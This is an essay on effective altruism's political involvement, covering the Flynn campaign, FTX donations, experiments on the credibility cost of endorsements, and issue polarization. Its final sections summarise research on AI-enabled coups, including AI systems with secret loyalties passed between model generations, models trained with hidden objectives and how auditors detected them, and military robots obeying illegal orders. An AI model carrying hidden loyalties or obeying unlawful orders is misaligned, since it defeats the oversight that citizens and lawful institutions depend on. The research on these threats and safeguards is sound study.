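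Most of the money came from the super PAC Protect Our Future. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*, almost all of its funds came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of EA's largest donors. A researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, said the spending was several times the previous record for one group in a House primary. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10,452,690 spent supporting Flynn and $935,705 spent opposing Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and Flynn's main rival.

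Salinas won with 37% of the vote. Flynn came second of nine with 18.5%, or 13,052 votes, so the super PAC spent about $870 for each vote he received. Some of those people would have voted for Flynn anyway, so each extra vote cost more than that, probably more than the $1,000 at the top of 80,000 Hours' range for television advertising. A poll on 2 and 3 May had put Salinas on 18% and Flynn on 14%, with many voters undecided. Protect Our Future reported spending another $2.8 million on the race from 3 May onwards, but Flynn gained less than five points between the poll and the result, while Salinas gained about 19.

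In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, Daniel Eth (2022) blamed the defeat mainly on Flynn's lack of recent local ties and political experience. Flynn had grown up in the area but moved back only in 2020, and had voted in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. Eth noted that other candidates whom Bankman-Fried supported with $1 million to $2 million each had more experience, and that several had won their primaries or looked likely to. This fits his explanation but doesn't show that the money helped them, since donors also like to back favourites.

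Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, was blunter in the comments, writing that voters saw more advertising than in any earlier race and still did not know who Flynn was. His website said that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her what he had actually done. Federal records showed fewer than 10 contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. Greenough was surprised that Flynn's supporters had not paid more attention to how little backing he had in the state. Reflecting on his own gift to Flynn in *Coming around to political donations*, Kaufman (2026) similarly concluded that donors should find out early whether voters like the candidate and treat earlier local election wins as a valuable sign.

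The size of the spending also drew opposition. A super PAC aligned with the Democratic leadership in the House announced about $1 million for Flynn around 10 April, and the other candidates held a joint press conference to denounce it. Ten days later BOLD PAC, which works to elect Hispanic Democrats, began spending for Salinas. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky, because this race was the only viable chance to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House that year. Another commenter, _pk, argued from the dates that BOLD PAC was responding to the leadership's spending. If so, outside spending for Flynn prompted spending for his opponent, much as Scott Alexander's sceptic had predicted for campaign spending in general.

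In the last week Protect Our Future turned to attacks. One advertisement called Salinas a "Drug Company Lobbyist", but Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the Forum, found that the source it cited described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. The closest support he could find was that Express Scripts, a prescription drug company, had been one of her 11 clients in 2014 and had given her campaign $250 in 2018. He called the advertisement "very misleading", and others on the Forum said they did not want to be associated with it. Flynn could not legally have coordinated the super PAC's advertisements with it, but the people who ran and funded the super PAC could have stopped them.

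Eth worried that the campaign had harmed the community's reasoning. Some supporters cited a betting market that gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each as proof that the race would be close, so that small donations might decide it. But even odds can also reflect uncertainty about who will win, and an uncertain race can still end in a wide margin. Eth thought most of them would have seen this in another context. Another commenter, David Manheim, quoted a warning from Oliver Habryka that community leaders would punish anyone who criticised Flynn during the race. A former moderator who had donated thought this was wrong but agreed that weak arguments in favour of something are accepted more easily than weak arguments against it. Because this was a primary, hostility towards the other party explains very little of the problem, and loyalty to a friend was enough to cause it.

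Salinas then won the general election by only 2.5 points. Before that vote, *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6* complained to Flynn's donors that their money had forced her supporters to spend heavily in the primary. Greenough had argued that the donations would have done more for pandemic preparedness if spent on winning Salinas over. One Forum user doubted this, and the claim is hard to test. But pandemic campaigners now needed to persuade a new member of Congress whom their best-known donor had just paid to attack.

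### Bankman-Fried's gifts to both parties

Every candidate in ProPublica's list of Protect Our Future's spending was a Democrat. Bankman-Fried was also the second-largest donor to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, according to Fortune's *Campaign finance charges against girlfriend of FTX exec show political fallout* (2024). These records made him look like a Democratic donor, but after FTX failed in November 2022, prosecutors described a much larger operation that gave money to both parties, some of it under other people's names.

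Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023) reported that Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives gave more than $71 million in the two years before the 2022 midterms, and that more than 40% of the members of the next Congress had received some support from them. According to West Hawaii Today's *Top FTX executive sentenced to 7 1/2 years in prison* (2024), one of the executives, Ryan Salame, gave more than $24 million, mostly to Republicans, and later admitted to being a straw donor, giving someone else's money in his own name. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, was a straw donor to the left. The indictment quotes a political consultant who told a colleague of Bankman-Fried's that "being the center left face of our spending" would mean giving to progressive causes "for transactional purposes". Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors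 allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023) matched the gift under discussion to $1.1 million that Singh gave to a group supporting LGBTQ candidates.

The Department of Justice's *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced to 90 Months in Prison* counts more than 300 unlawful contributions worth tens of millions of dollars, made through straw donors or with corporate money. Fortune (2023) reported that an internal spreadsheet listed over $100 million in political contributions. Prosecutors and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy argued that most of the money came from customers' deposits. Prosecutors dropped a separate campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because of complications over extradition from the Bahamas (Fortune, 2024), but they restored the allegation in a later indictment, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*.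 A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

The donations were nominally bipartisan, on a scale few donors could match. They did nothing for EA's standing with Republicans, partly because so much of the money was given secretly. Giving openly to both parties can show politicians on each side that a donor is not their enemy, but secret gifts cannot do this, and when they are discovered they suggest that the donor was buying favours. The indictment accused Bankman-Fried of donating to improve his personal standing in Washington and to win over candidates who could help pass laws that suited FTX. Oregonians who had distrusted the crypto money behind Flynn had more reason to than they knew, although Eth thought that Flynn himself cared little about crypto.

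The scandal also undid one of Eth's more hopeful conclusions. Writing the day after the primary, he noted that the attacks had focused on crypto, money and Flynn's inexperience, and had hardly mentioned EA. He took this as evidence that running candidates was less dangerous to the movement's reputation than people feared. Six months later the donor behind the campaign was at the centre of a fraud case, and the coverage mentioned EA. The managers of the bankruptcy asked candidates, committees and charities to repay what they had received. The harm did not come from partisanship, so it does not prove that endorsing a candidate damages a movement. But a movement that depends on one very rich person for its political work is exposed to whatever that person is hiding, and nobody outside FTX could have discovered this from the public filings.

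### Advice and a hidden post in 2024

EA organisations were more cautious in the next US presidential election. *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers*, published before the 2024 British and American elections, listed several dangers of campaigning besides legal risks and polarisation. Campaigning might lower standards of reasoning and honesty, because people feel they must compete with others who value these less. It might also lead outsiders to suspect that effective altruists want power more than they want to do good. Newcomers to politics also make avoidable mistakes that give them and their ideas a reputation for naivety. All three warnings describe problems from 2022, though the advice does not mention Flynn or Bankman-Fried.

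Most of its practical rules separate people's private political activity from their EA roles. Staff may campaign or donate in their own country as private citizens, but not from a work email address, in a newsletter, through a contact list they have because of their job, or in a chat group where they represent a charity. They also should not make campaign announcements at the charity's events or knock on doors as its representative. The same caution applies to local groups that receive a charity's money. A group may hold a discussion of how the parties' policies or records compare on EA causes, as long as the organisers do not imply that EA backs one of them. Anyone who represents EA and hears from a journalist about a candidate can ask CEA's communications staff for help. People who want to campaign abroad should first check the law, especially if they hope to get a visa.

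The staff warned that even a phrase like "holding elected officials accountable" might imply disapproval of a candidate. They were passing on a cautious reading of the law, and the IRS's own cases leave charities more room to criticise officials by name. But a group organiser who followed the advice strictly would find it hard to say much about democratic backsliding in an election year, because opposing it mostly means holding officials accountable.

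On 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, Matthew Rendall posted a short argument on the EA Forum that one presidential candidate was much better than the other on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad, and urged American readers to vote accordingly. Within an hour, readers' votes had given the post a score of 23, but soon afterwards it disappeared from the front page. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) asked the moderators to justify this. The site's description of the Personal Blog mentioned topics that are far from EA, of interest to few readers or hard to discuss rationally. Rendall wrote that only the last could apply, and that if EA could not discuss an election rationally, this was a "troubling commentary" on the movement.

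JP Addison, a moderator, replied by quoting the policy. Its first rule made the decision easy because Rendall had told people how to vote. The argument that followed was about whether the rule was a good one.

A commenter called lilly saw a double standard, because the Forum had given front-page space to long and bitter quarrels about the conduct of a small organisation called Nonlinear, which affected far fewer people than a presidential election. Neel Nanda agreed that this was inconsistent but wanted the moderators to hide the quarrels too. He also rejected lilly's suggestion that readers' votes should decide, because posts that make people angry often get high scores. Habryka, who had warned two years earlier about pressure to support Flynn, defended the moderators, saying that very few topics are as hard to discuss rationally as US party politics.

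Jason, another defender, was more concerned about how the site would look. He expected nearly all the partisan posts about America to favour one side, and visitors would see them in the movement's main public space, even though EA would have to work with whoever won. He was also reluctant to let moderators choose which discussions of which candidates to promote, given the legal limits on a charity. This is an argument against ever using the exception for a candidate who threatens civilisation, although nobody in the thread mentioned it.

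James Herbert asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the Forum, and got few. Larks named posts that attacked people in EA for associating with someone on the right, and Ben Millwood mentioned the quarrel over Manifest, a 2024 conference whose guests included people with views that some considered racist. Neither example was about whom to vote for. Another commenter, harfe, recalled that political discussions had been quite civilised, but suspected that this was because the policy kept them rare. That may be right, but it makes the policy impossible to judge from the Forum's own record, because supporters could cite both good and bad discussions as evidence for it.

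Herbert proposed relaxing the policy to see what happened, since the moderators could always tighten it again. In a separate comment, another reader proposed a trial period with political posts on the front page. David Reinstein favored weighing the risk of incivility against the importance of the subject, which would have let in posts about elections and kept out personal drama. Habryka thought spaces with more trust, such as sessions at the EA Global conferences, would suit election talk better than the front page. Herbert replied that people did not generally consider those events a good fit either.

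## What evidence says about the cost of taking sides

EA Forum members argued for years about how much campaigning would harm the movement, with little evidence except anecdotes. Campaigning could do harm in three ways. Supporters of the other party may trust EA less. Officials of that party may refuse to hire EA members or hear their advice. The issue itself may also become polarized, so that a politician who takes it up seems disloyal to one side. Researchers have run good experiments on lost trust, but the evidence on lost access is mostly stories from Washington, and the evidence on polarization is mainly historical.

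### Endorsing a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 American adults for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Biden supporters were somewhat overrepresented in the sample. A random half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article, and the others read about the journal's new page design. Everyone then answered questions about *Nature*, the candidates and scientists in general.

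The table shows how reading about the endorsement affected the 3,885 people who favoured Trump or Biden. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05* |
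| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05* |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02* |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02* | +0.01* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Nature* lost a great deal of trust among Trump supporters and gained almost none among Biden supporters. The gap between their views of how well informed the journal is became about three and a half times as wide. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, but only 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. The endorsement barely changed opinions of how Biden and Trump handled the pandemic or used science.

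*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reran the original analysis with other methods and some unpublished data. It also found a loss of trust in *Nature*, but weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen.

Newer experiments did find a general loss. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections, with 6,281 people in all. Participants read either a neutral description of a journal or the same description with excerpts from its statement on the candidates. The excerpts lowered trust in science, mainly among moderates and conservatives. Pielke reports in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that liberals' responses were small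 and not statistically significant. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, a 2020 account in The Conversation of what appear to be two of the same experiments, calls the effect small. Still, the fall among moderates suggests that a group endorsing a Democrat could lose trust beyond the right.

Some of the journals' statements in 2020 criticised Trump without endorsing Biden. Zhang left open whether criticism alone would do as much damage as an endorsement. The later experiments used both kinds of statement, but their main result combines them, so it does not settle the question. The question matters a good deal to American charities, which may criticise but not endorse.

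Participants in these experiments also had to read the statement and then answer questions straight away. Few voters read a journal's editorials, and Zhang could not tell how long the distrust would last.

### Advocating a policy

Advocating a policy seems to damage credibility less. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment on climate advocacy, published in 2017 and described by a member of the team in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults each read the biography and a single Facebook post of a fictional climate scientist called Dave Wilson. According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the posts represented six levels of advocacy, from only reporting that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million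 to calling for specific action, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. Wilson's credibility hardly changed from one post to another, and neither did that of scientists as a group. His credibility slipped a little when he called for more nuclear power stations, which suggests that people cared more about what he advocated than about whether he advocated anything.

Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Kotcher's team did not test rallies, opinion articles or statements by institutions.

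Together, the Kotcher and Zhang experiments appear to support EA's usual practice of taking sides on policies but not on candidates. Zhang reads them that way, and borrows from Donner the idea that the risk to credibility rises with the degree of advocacy. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Kotcher's was about a single unknown scientist in 2014, and Zhang's was about a world-famous institution after a bitter election.

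Later studies suggest that avoiding candidates only partly protects credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist. In the first study, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. The 491 participants rated this scientist slightly less competent than the other, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally. In the second study, police had arrested the activist for blocking trains. The 636 participants trusted this scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations less, and the scientist's whole field 0.25 less. People further to the left minded less. Even so, the arrested scientist's findings kept most of their credibility, which participants rated at 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2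 for the other scientist's. Because each participant rated both scientists, the contrast may have been sharper than it would be in real life.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reached a milder result with 2,856 Americans. According to Thürmer and colleagues, it found that a scientist lost no credibility by joining a protest against oil and gas drilling. But the study compared joining a protest with endorsing one, and did not include a scientist who stayed out of the matter.

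Even individuals lose credibility when they take a party's side. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics with political leanings based on real tweets. Respondents found a strongly Democratic scientist 11% less credible than a neutral one, and a strongly Republican scientist 39% less credible. A second sample of 2,000 people confirmed the main findings. The 11% figure is an average across respondents. Democratic respondents trusted Democratic and neutral scientists about equally, so the loss of credibility for Democratic scientists came mostly from everyone else.

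In another test, some of the fictional economists did no more than share research on a politically charged subject. Republicans found them less credible when the research did not suit their side. A think tank that published a careful study of how a government was weakening the courts might also lose some credibility, even if it never named a candidate.

### From journals to a small movement

It is hard to say how much of this applies to EA, which is neither a journal nor a profession. Before showing participants the endorsement, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. If this pattern is general, taking sides does more damage to an organisation that people believe is neutral than to one they already consider partisan. EA is seen both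 ways. A donor who knows GiveWell only for its malaria research may be surprised to see it take a side, but the Trump administration, which turned against EA in 2026, would not be.

Think tanks also depend less on the general public than *Nature* does. They need the attention of perhaps a few dozen officials and their staff, who follow politics for a living and are far more likely than an ordinary voter to hear about an endorsement. But those officials may keep using research from people they dislike if it is good and nobody else has done it. Surveys of the public are weak evidence of how officials would react in either respect.

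The damage may spread further in a small movement. Zhang suspected that the endorsement lowered trust in scientists generally because *Nature* is famous enough to represent all of them. A few funders and philosophers are much better known than anyone else in EA, so a political act by one of them could plausibly hurt a malaria charity that had no part in it.

EA's customs let people act politically as private citizens in ways their organisations may not. An episode that Pielke recounts suggests that outsiders may not accept this distinction. Frank Press was president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the early 1980s, when Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence system known as "Star Wars". Around 60% of the Academy's members signed a petition against it. The Academy itself took no position, but Press believed that politicians would now dismiss anything it wrote on the subject, however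 balanced the committee, and the Academy never produced a study. This is one man's recollection more than 20 years later, and he may have misjudged how Washington would react. Still, an official who knows that 70% of effective altruists lean left could easily dismiss an EA think tank's work, as Press expected politicians to dismiss the Academy's.

### What a donation does to a government career

Individuals can lose access too, but there is less evidence about them. The fullest attempt to estimate this loss is *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an October 2025 post for technical people who might one day work on AI in the US government. Its writer, also a technical person, consulted roughly seven people in policy.

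Donations to candidates are public and searchable by name, and how much they affect a donor's chances of getting a federal job depends on the job. The president's administration appoints about 4,000 people to political positions and has always checked their loyalty. One writer had heard of someone who missed a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years before. Nearly all the other 2.4 million or so federal employees are civil servants, and it is illegal to screen them by party. The writer thought the Trump administration might sometimes be doing so anyway, and guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made a civil service job about 20% harder to get. Donations seemed to matter little for technical jobs below the leadership, but the administration had created a class of about 50,000 positions without the traditional protections against political screening.

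According to the post, giving to both parties does not make a donor look neutral, and someone who has given to the wrong party would need to give the other about five times as much and have a good story about a change of heart. This limits bipartisanship as a strategy for individuals, though its effect may be different for an organisation.

The post turns all this into rules, of which these are the main ones:

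- People who plan to give less than $500 to politics in a year should give nothing.
- People who are seriously considering a policy career, and would work for a Republican administration, should also give nothing. The exception is for those who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and do not want a political appointment from a Democrat. They should give only to Republicans.
- Anyone else who would be an exceptionally good fit for a Republican administration should not give to Democrats.

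Most other technical people can donate as they like. The writer expected the government to need only one to five very senior AI specialists from this circle, and worried that people would be too cautious.

The first rule is the easiest to defend. 80,000 Hours estimates that each extra vote costs $100 to $1,000, so a $25 donation adds at most a quarter of a vote, but it goes on the same public record as a large one. An earlier Forum post, *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, reported that people had accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs by donating less than $10.

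The rest of the evidence depends on guesswork. The 20% figure is one person's estimate, and people in Washington are more likely to repeat the story of a job lost over a $25 donation than to mention a colleague the government hired despite a donation. One reader suggested that if a recognisable group regularly gave to both parties because of a single issue, officials would learn to interpret its gifts differently. Others doubted that this would be common enough, because most donors care more about their party. The post says that public ties to EA or AI safety may be a bigger obstacle than party affiliation, and that this was also true under Biden. Someone who works for a well-known EA organisation may therefore gain little by not donating.

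The advice also has a partisan effect. Under it, people who want to keep their options open should give to Republicans or to nobody, because the party in power is most likely to punish them. The writer admits that acting on strong versions of this worry is a little like giving in to blackmail. That is a serious objection for someone whose main fear is a government that fills its offices with loyalists.

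### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters have time to study carbon prices or AI auditing, so many adopt the position of politicians they trust, and some reject whatever the other side's leaders support. Political scientists call these signals from leaders elite cues. When leaders split over an issue, their cues can split the public too, even if the facts have not changed.

Climate change is the example usually given as a warning against taking sides. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, favoured capping carbon emissions and letting companies trade permits. A few years later hardly any leading Republican did, and the parties' voters were far apart as well. One explanation is that the cause's most famous advocate, Al Gore, was a former Democratic vice president, which gave Republicans a reason to distrust it. Another is that companies and conservative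 groups with a stake in the outcome worked to discredit the science. *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Mills and St. Clair, 2025) quotes an account of this second kind, which blames American business leaders' efforts for conservatives' distrust of science in general.

If prominent Democrats polarized the climate issue by championing it, AI safety campaigners should be careful about whom they publicly associate with. But if well-funded opposition was the main cause, AI safety could become polarized too, however careful they are. Large super PACs were already attacking politicians who supported AI safety in 2025, according to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*.

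Some polarization has little to do with what campaigners say. *Dynamic Landscape of Institutional Trust*, which followed 26,423 Americans from 2020 to 2023, found that Republicans lost trust in the presidency after Biden's victory and that changes in this trust spread to scientists and the media. Broad popularity can also fade. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary of a 2026 study, Republicans in the 1970s were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists, but today Democrats express much more. Pielke cites a 2024 survey in which 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had confidence in scientists.

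Experiments offer slight evidence that an issue can gain a partisan supporter without losing support from the other side. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and reminded half of them that the journal had endorsed Biden. The reminder had no measurable effect on whether Trump supporters believed in human-caused climate change, even though they now distrusted the journal. But Trump and Biden supporters were already almost a full standard deviation apart on that question, and a partisan signal may have a much larger effect on an issue that isn't already divided.

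Opinion on AI looked much less divided in 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, reported on a *Politico* survey of more than 2,000 American adults that September. If they were developing AI and began to see signs that it could destroy humanity, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop and hope that other labs did the same. An 11-point gap with a majority on each side is small for American politics. But the question was about a hypothetical decision in a laboratory, and people who would stop work themselves may still dislike a new federal regulator. Wilkins's conclusion that a candidate who opposed AI would crush one who favoured it goes well beyond the data.

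### Lovely's case for partisan allies

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued at the end of November that fear of polarization was holding campaigners back. He claimed that politicians who embrace an already popular issue improve their own image without hurting the issue's, and he thought aggressive regulation of AI companies had become such an issue. He also thought that Trump was probably the only person who could bring about a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and that Trump would do it only under heavy public pressure. Lovely argued that campaigners should want the support of partisan figures, because many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan. He wanted campaigners to fund and support right-wing groups too.

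Lovely gave several examples. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border did not make him want a looser policy. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, many people on the right wrote that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

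The examples support a narrower claim than the one Lovely makes. On tariffs, Minneapolis and the border, a president was already doing something unpopular, and critics wanted less of it. AI campaigners want a president to start doing something, and Lovely expects Trump to resist because it might hurt the stock market. Investors' alarm also gave Trump a reason to retreat on tariffs, so it is unclear how much credit the partisan critics deserve. The posts about Sanders come from people who chose to speak up, and anyone on the right who warmed to the cameras because Sanders attacked them had less reason to post.

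Lovely also picked cases in which partisan pressure succeeded or did no harm. Both parties once supported climate policy and had confidence in scientists, but one party has since lost much of that support and confidence. These declines don't prove that partisan allies were to blame, but anyone who claims that popular issues are safe has to explain them.

Lovely argued that groups rarely reject donors for also funding the other side, and that corporations fund both sides all the time. He thought donors famous for being partisan, like George Soros or Charles Koch, might be an exception. But *Considerations around career costs of political donations* reports that some think tanks refuse money from people who merely seem partisan, especially if they seem left-wing. According to the post, this matters mainly to people who will give at least $1 million in their lifetime. EA's largest funders, Moskovitz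 and Tuna, are well above that level, and their 2016 pledges against Trump are public.

Even where Lovely is right, his argument applies only to causes that are already popular. Most Republicans in the *Politico* survey would stop building an AI that seemed likely to destroy humanity. But they may not listen to a warning that a president they voted for might use AI to stay in power, and they are least likely to believe it from a Democrat. Lovely's case for partisan allies is therefore much stronger for a campaign to slow AI development than for one against AI-enabled authoritarianism.

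## How AI-enabled authoritarianism came to be studied without naming parties, 2024 to 2026

The earliest EA research on AI-enabled authoritarianism did not need to persuade any president's voters, because it was about dictators in general.

In August 2024 Stephen Clare wrote an article for 80,000 Hours on "stable totalitarianism", meaning a regime that keeps near-total control over its people for a very long time. 80,000 Hours introduced it with *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), which explains that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, because resistance, war or succession struggles brought them down. Advanced AI could help a dictator watch the population and hold on to power, perhaps indefinitely. The crimes it mentions are the Holocaust and the Cambodian genocide, which neither American party has any reason to defend.

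In *Stable totalitarianism*, the Forum version of the article, 80,000 Hours ranked the problem as an "emerging challenge", meaning that it might be extremely pressing but its nature was still unclear. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. One of Clare's reasons was that other countries would have a strong incentive to stop such a regime. But if the takeover begins inside the strongest country, the others may be too weak to stop it. Althaus thought the risk was considerably higher, but he was estimating the chance that a totalitarian regime controls a non-trivial share of humanity's future, which could happen much more easily.

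### Why seizing power takes people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while working at Open Philanthropy, though the views are their own.

Their argument starts from the premise that rulers need people to carry out orders, and that those people can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their jobs rather than carry out Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

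But a coup doesn't need many supporters if everyone else stands aside. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson explained how such small groups can succeed, using a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each wants to be on the side that will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have the army's support. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who hate the plotters conclude that the others have accepted the coup, and go along with it. This rarely works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of their colleagues.

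AI could remove the need for human supporters. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They also estimate how much of this labour there might be. By 2030 the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. If each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, that makes roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between

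10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. But even a million tireless workers who never refuse an order would be a powerful workforce for an aspiring dictator.

Davidson also described a slower danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries did better with an educated, free population, and that AI might reverse this. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as some oil-rich states can neglect theirs.

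### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and private access

One of the coup report's three risk factors is "singular loyalty", meaning that AI systems in a government or army could be openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state might argue that, as commander of the armed forces, he should have robots that obey his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, the military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help him stage a coup, although nobody intended this. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots simply to follow the president might be completely legal under current US law.

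AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their owner while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the people most likely to arrange this. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with AI could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation could pass it on until the army bought a system that had it. By 2025 researchers had already trained models with hidden objectives, though these were basic and easy to find. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors who could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Outside auditors may therefore need access that companies are reluctant to give.

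The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, within four months of AI fully taking over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company four months behind its rival would then be about three years behind in ability. Senior people at the leading company, or at a government agency that had taken it over, could cite security to demand the strongest systems for themselves. They could then use those systems to plan a coup or to give AI systems loyalties that others could not detect.

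Davidson and colleagues "make no claims" about how many people would want to seize power. This lets them analyse the opportunities for a coup without judging any politician. But the chance of a coup also depends on whether anyone would take the opportunity, so readers who want to estimate the danger in their own country have to judge its leaders for themselves.

### How an elected leader could do it

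The paper describes several ways someone could use military AI to take over. They could command robots that obey only them, activate robots that are secretly loyal to them, hack the army's machines, or have automated factories build a private force before anyone noticed.

Democratic backsliding is another route, and it needs no robots. Scholars call it an executive coup if it goes far enough. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use them all, and could enforce the law selectively against opponents. AI could replace employees who might refuse an order or report it, including those at bodies such as electoral commissions. It could also help the leader win elections by large margins and find loopholes in the constitution.

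In the report's fictional example, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslide victories with the help of AI-written messages. He has opponents watched and sued. He also stages a cyberattack on his own country, which people blame on a foreign power, and uses the attack to claim emergency powers. He then dissolves the legislature, and nobody is strong enough to object.

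Conservative critics have a point about the early part of this story, because elected governments are supposed to be able to win elections and replace unhelpful officials, and voters may have asked for both. The faked cyberattack is plainly criminal, but by the time it happens, it may be too late to stop the leader.

### Which safeguards are partisan

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards for AI companies and for governments, without sorting them by how partisan they are. The safeguards differ a great deal in this respect.

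| Political difficulty | Examples from the report |
|---|---|
| Any party could accept it in advance | Audits for secret loyalties; military AI from several suppliers; protection for whistleblowers |
| It limits whoever holds office now | Shared command of military AI; oversight by the legislature; a ban on using government AI for partisan ends |
| Someone has to judge a particular leader | AI that refuses an order its commander calls legal; a company's veto over a dangerous government use |

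Before the army buys an AI system, independent auditors could examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced the data. The developer would also record a digital fingerprint of the model straight after training, so that people could later check whether it had been altered. Presidents of either party would want to know if the army's robots secretly obeyed a technology executive, and finding out would take away none of their lawful powers. The company would bear most of the burden, in time and lost secrecy. Audits could still become partisan if the industry opposed them and one party took the industry's side.

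Shared command is harder for a sitting president to accept. Under the report's proposal, no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers, or would need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto them. The rule would apply to every president, starting with the current one. Suppose it takes effect with two years left in a president's term, and each party has an even chance of winning the next four-year term. The president's party would expect to lose sole command for four years, the two remaining plus an average of two in the next term, while the opposition would expect to lose it for two.

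If the rule began at the next inauguration instead, each party would expect to lose two years, and they might agree more easily. But the current president would not be bound by it until then, which defeats the purpose for anyone who thinks the current president is the danger.

Some safeguards cannot work unless someone judges what a particular leader is doing. Davidson and colleagues want military AI that sometimes refuses an order even when a commander insists it is legal. Suppose that, after a disputed election, a president cites an emergency law and sends robots to surround the buildings where officials are counting votes, and a judge orders the robots to leave. Someone, or some AI system, has to decide whether the president is protecting the count or trying to steal the election. Davidson and colleagues admit it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when the two sides make contradictory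 claims.

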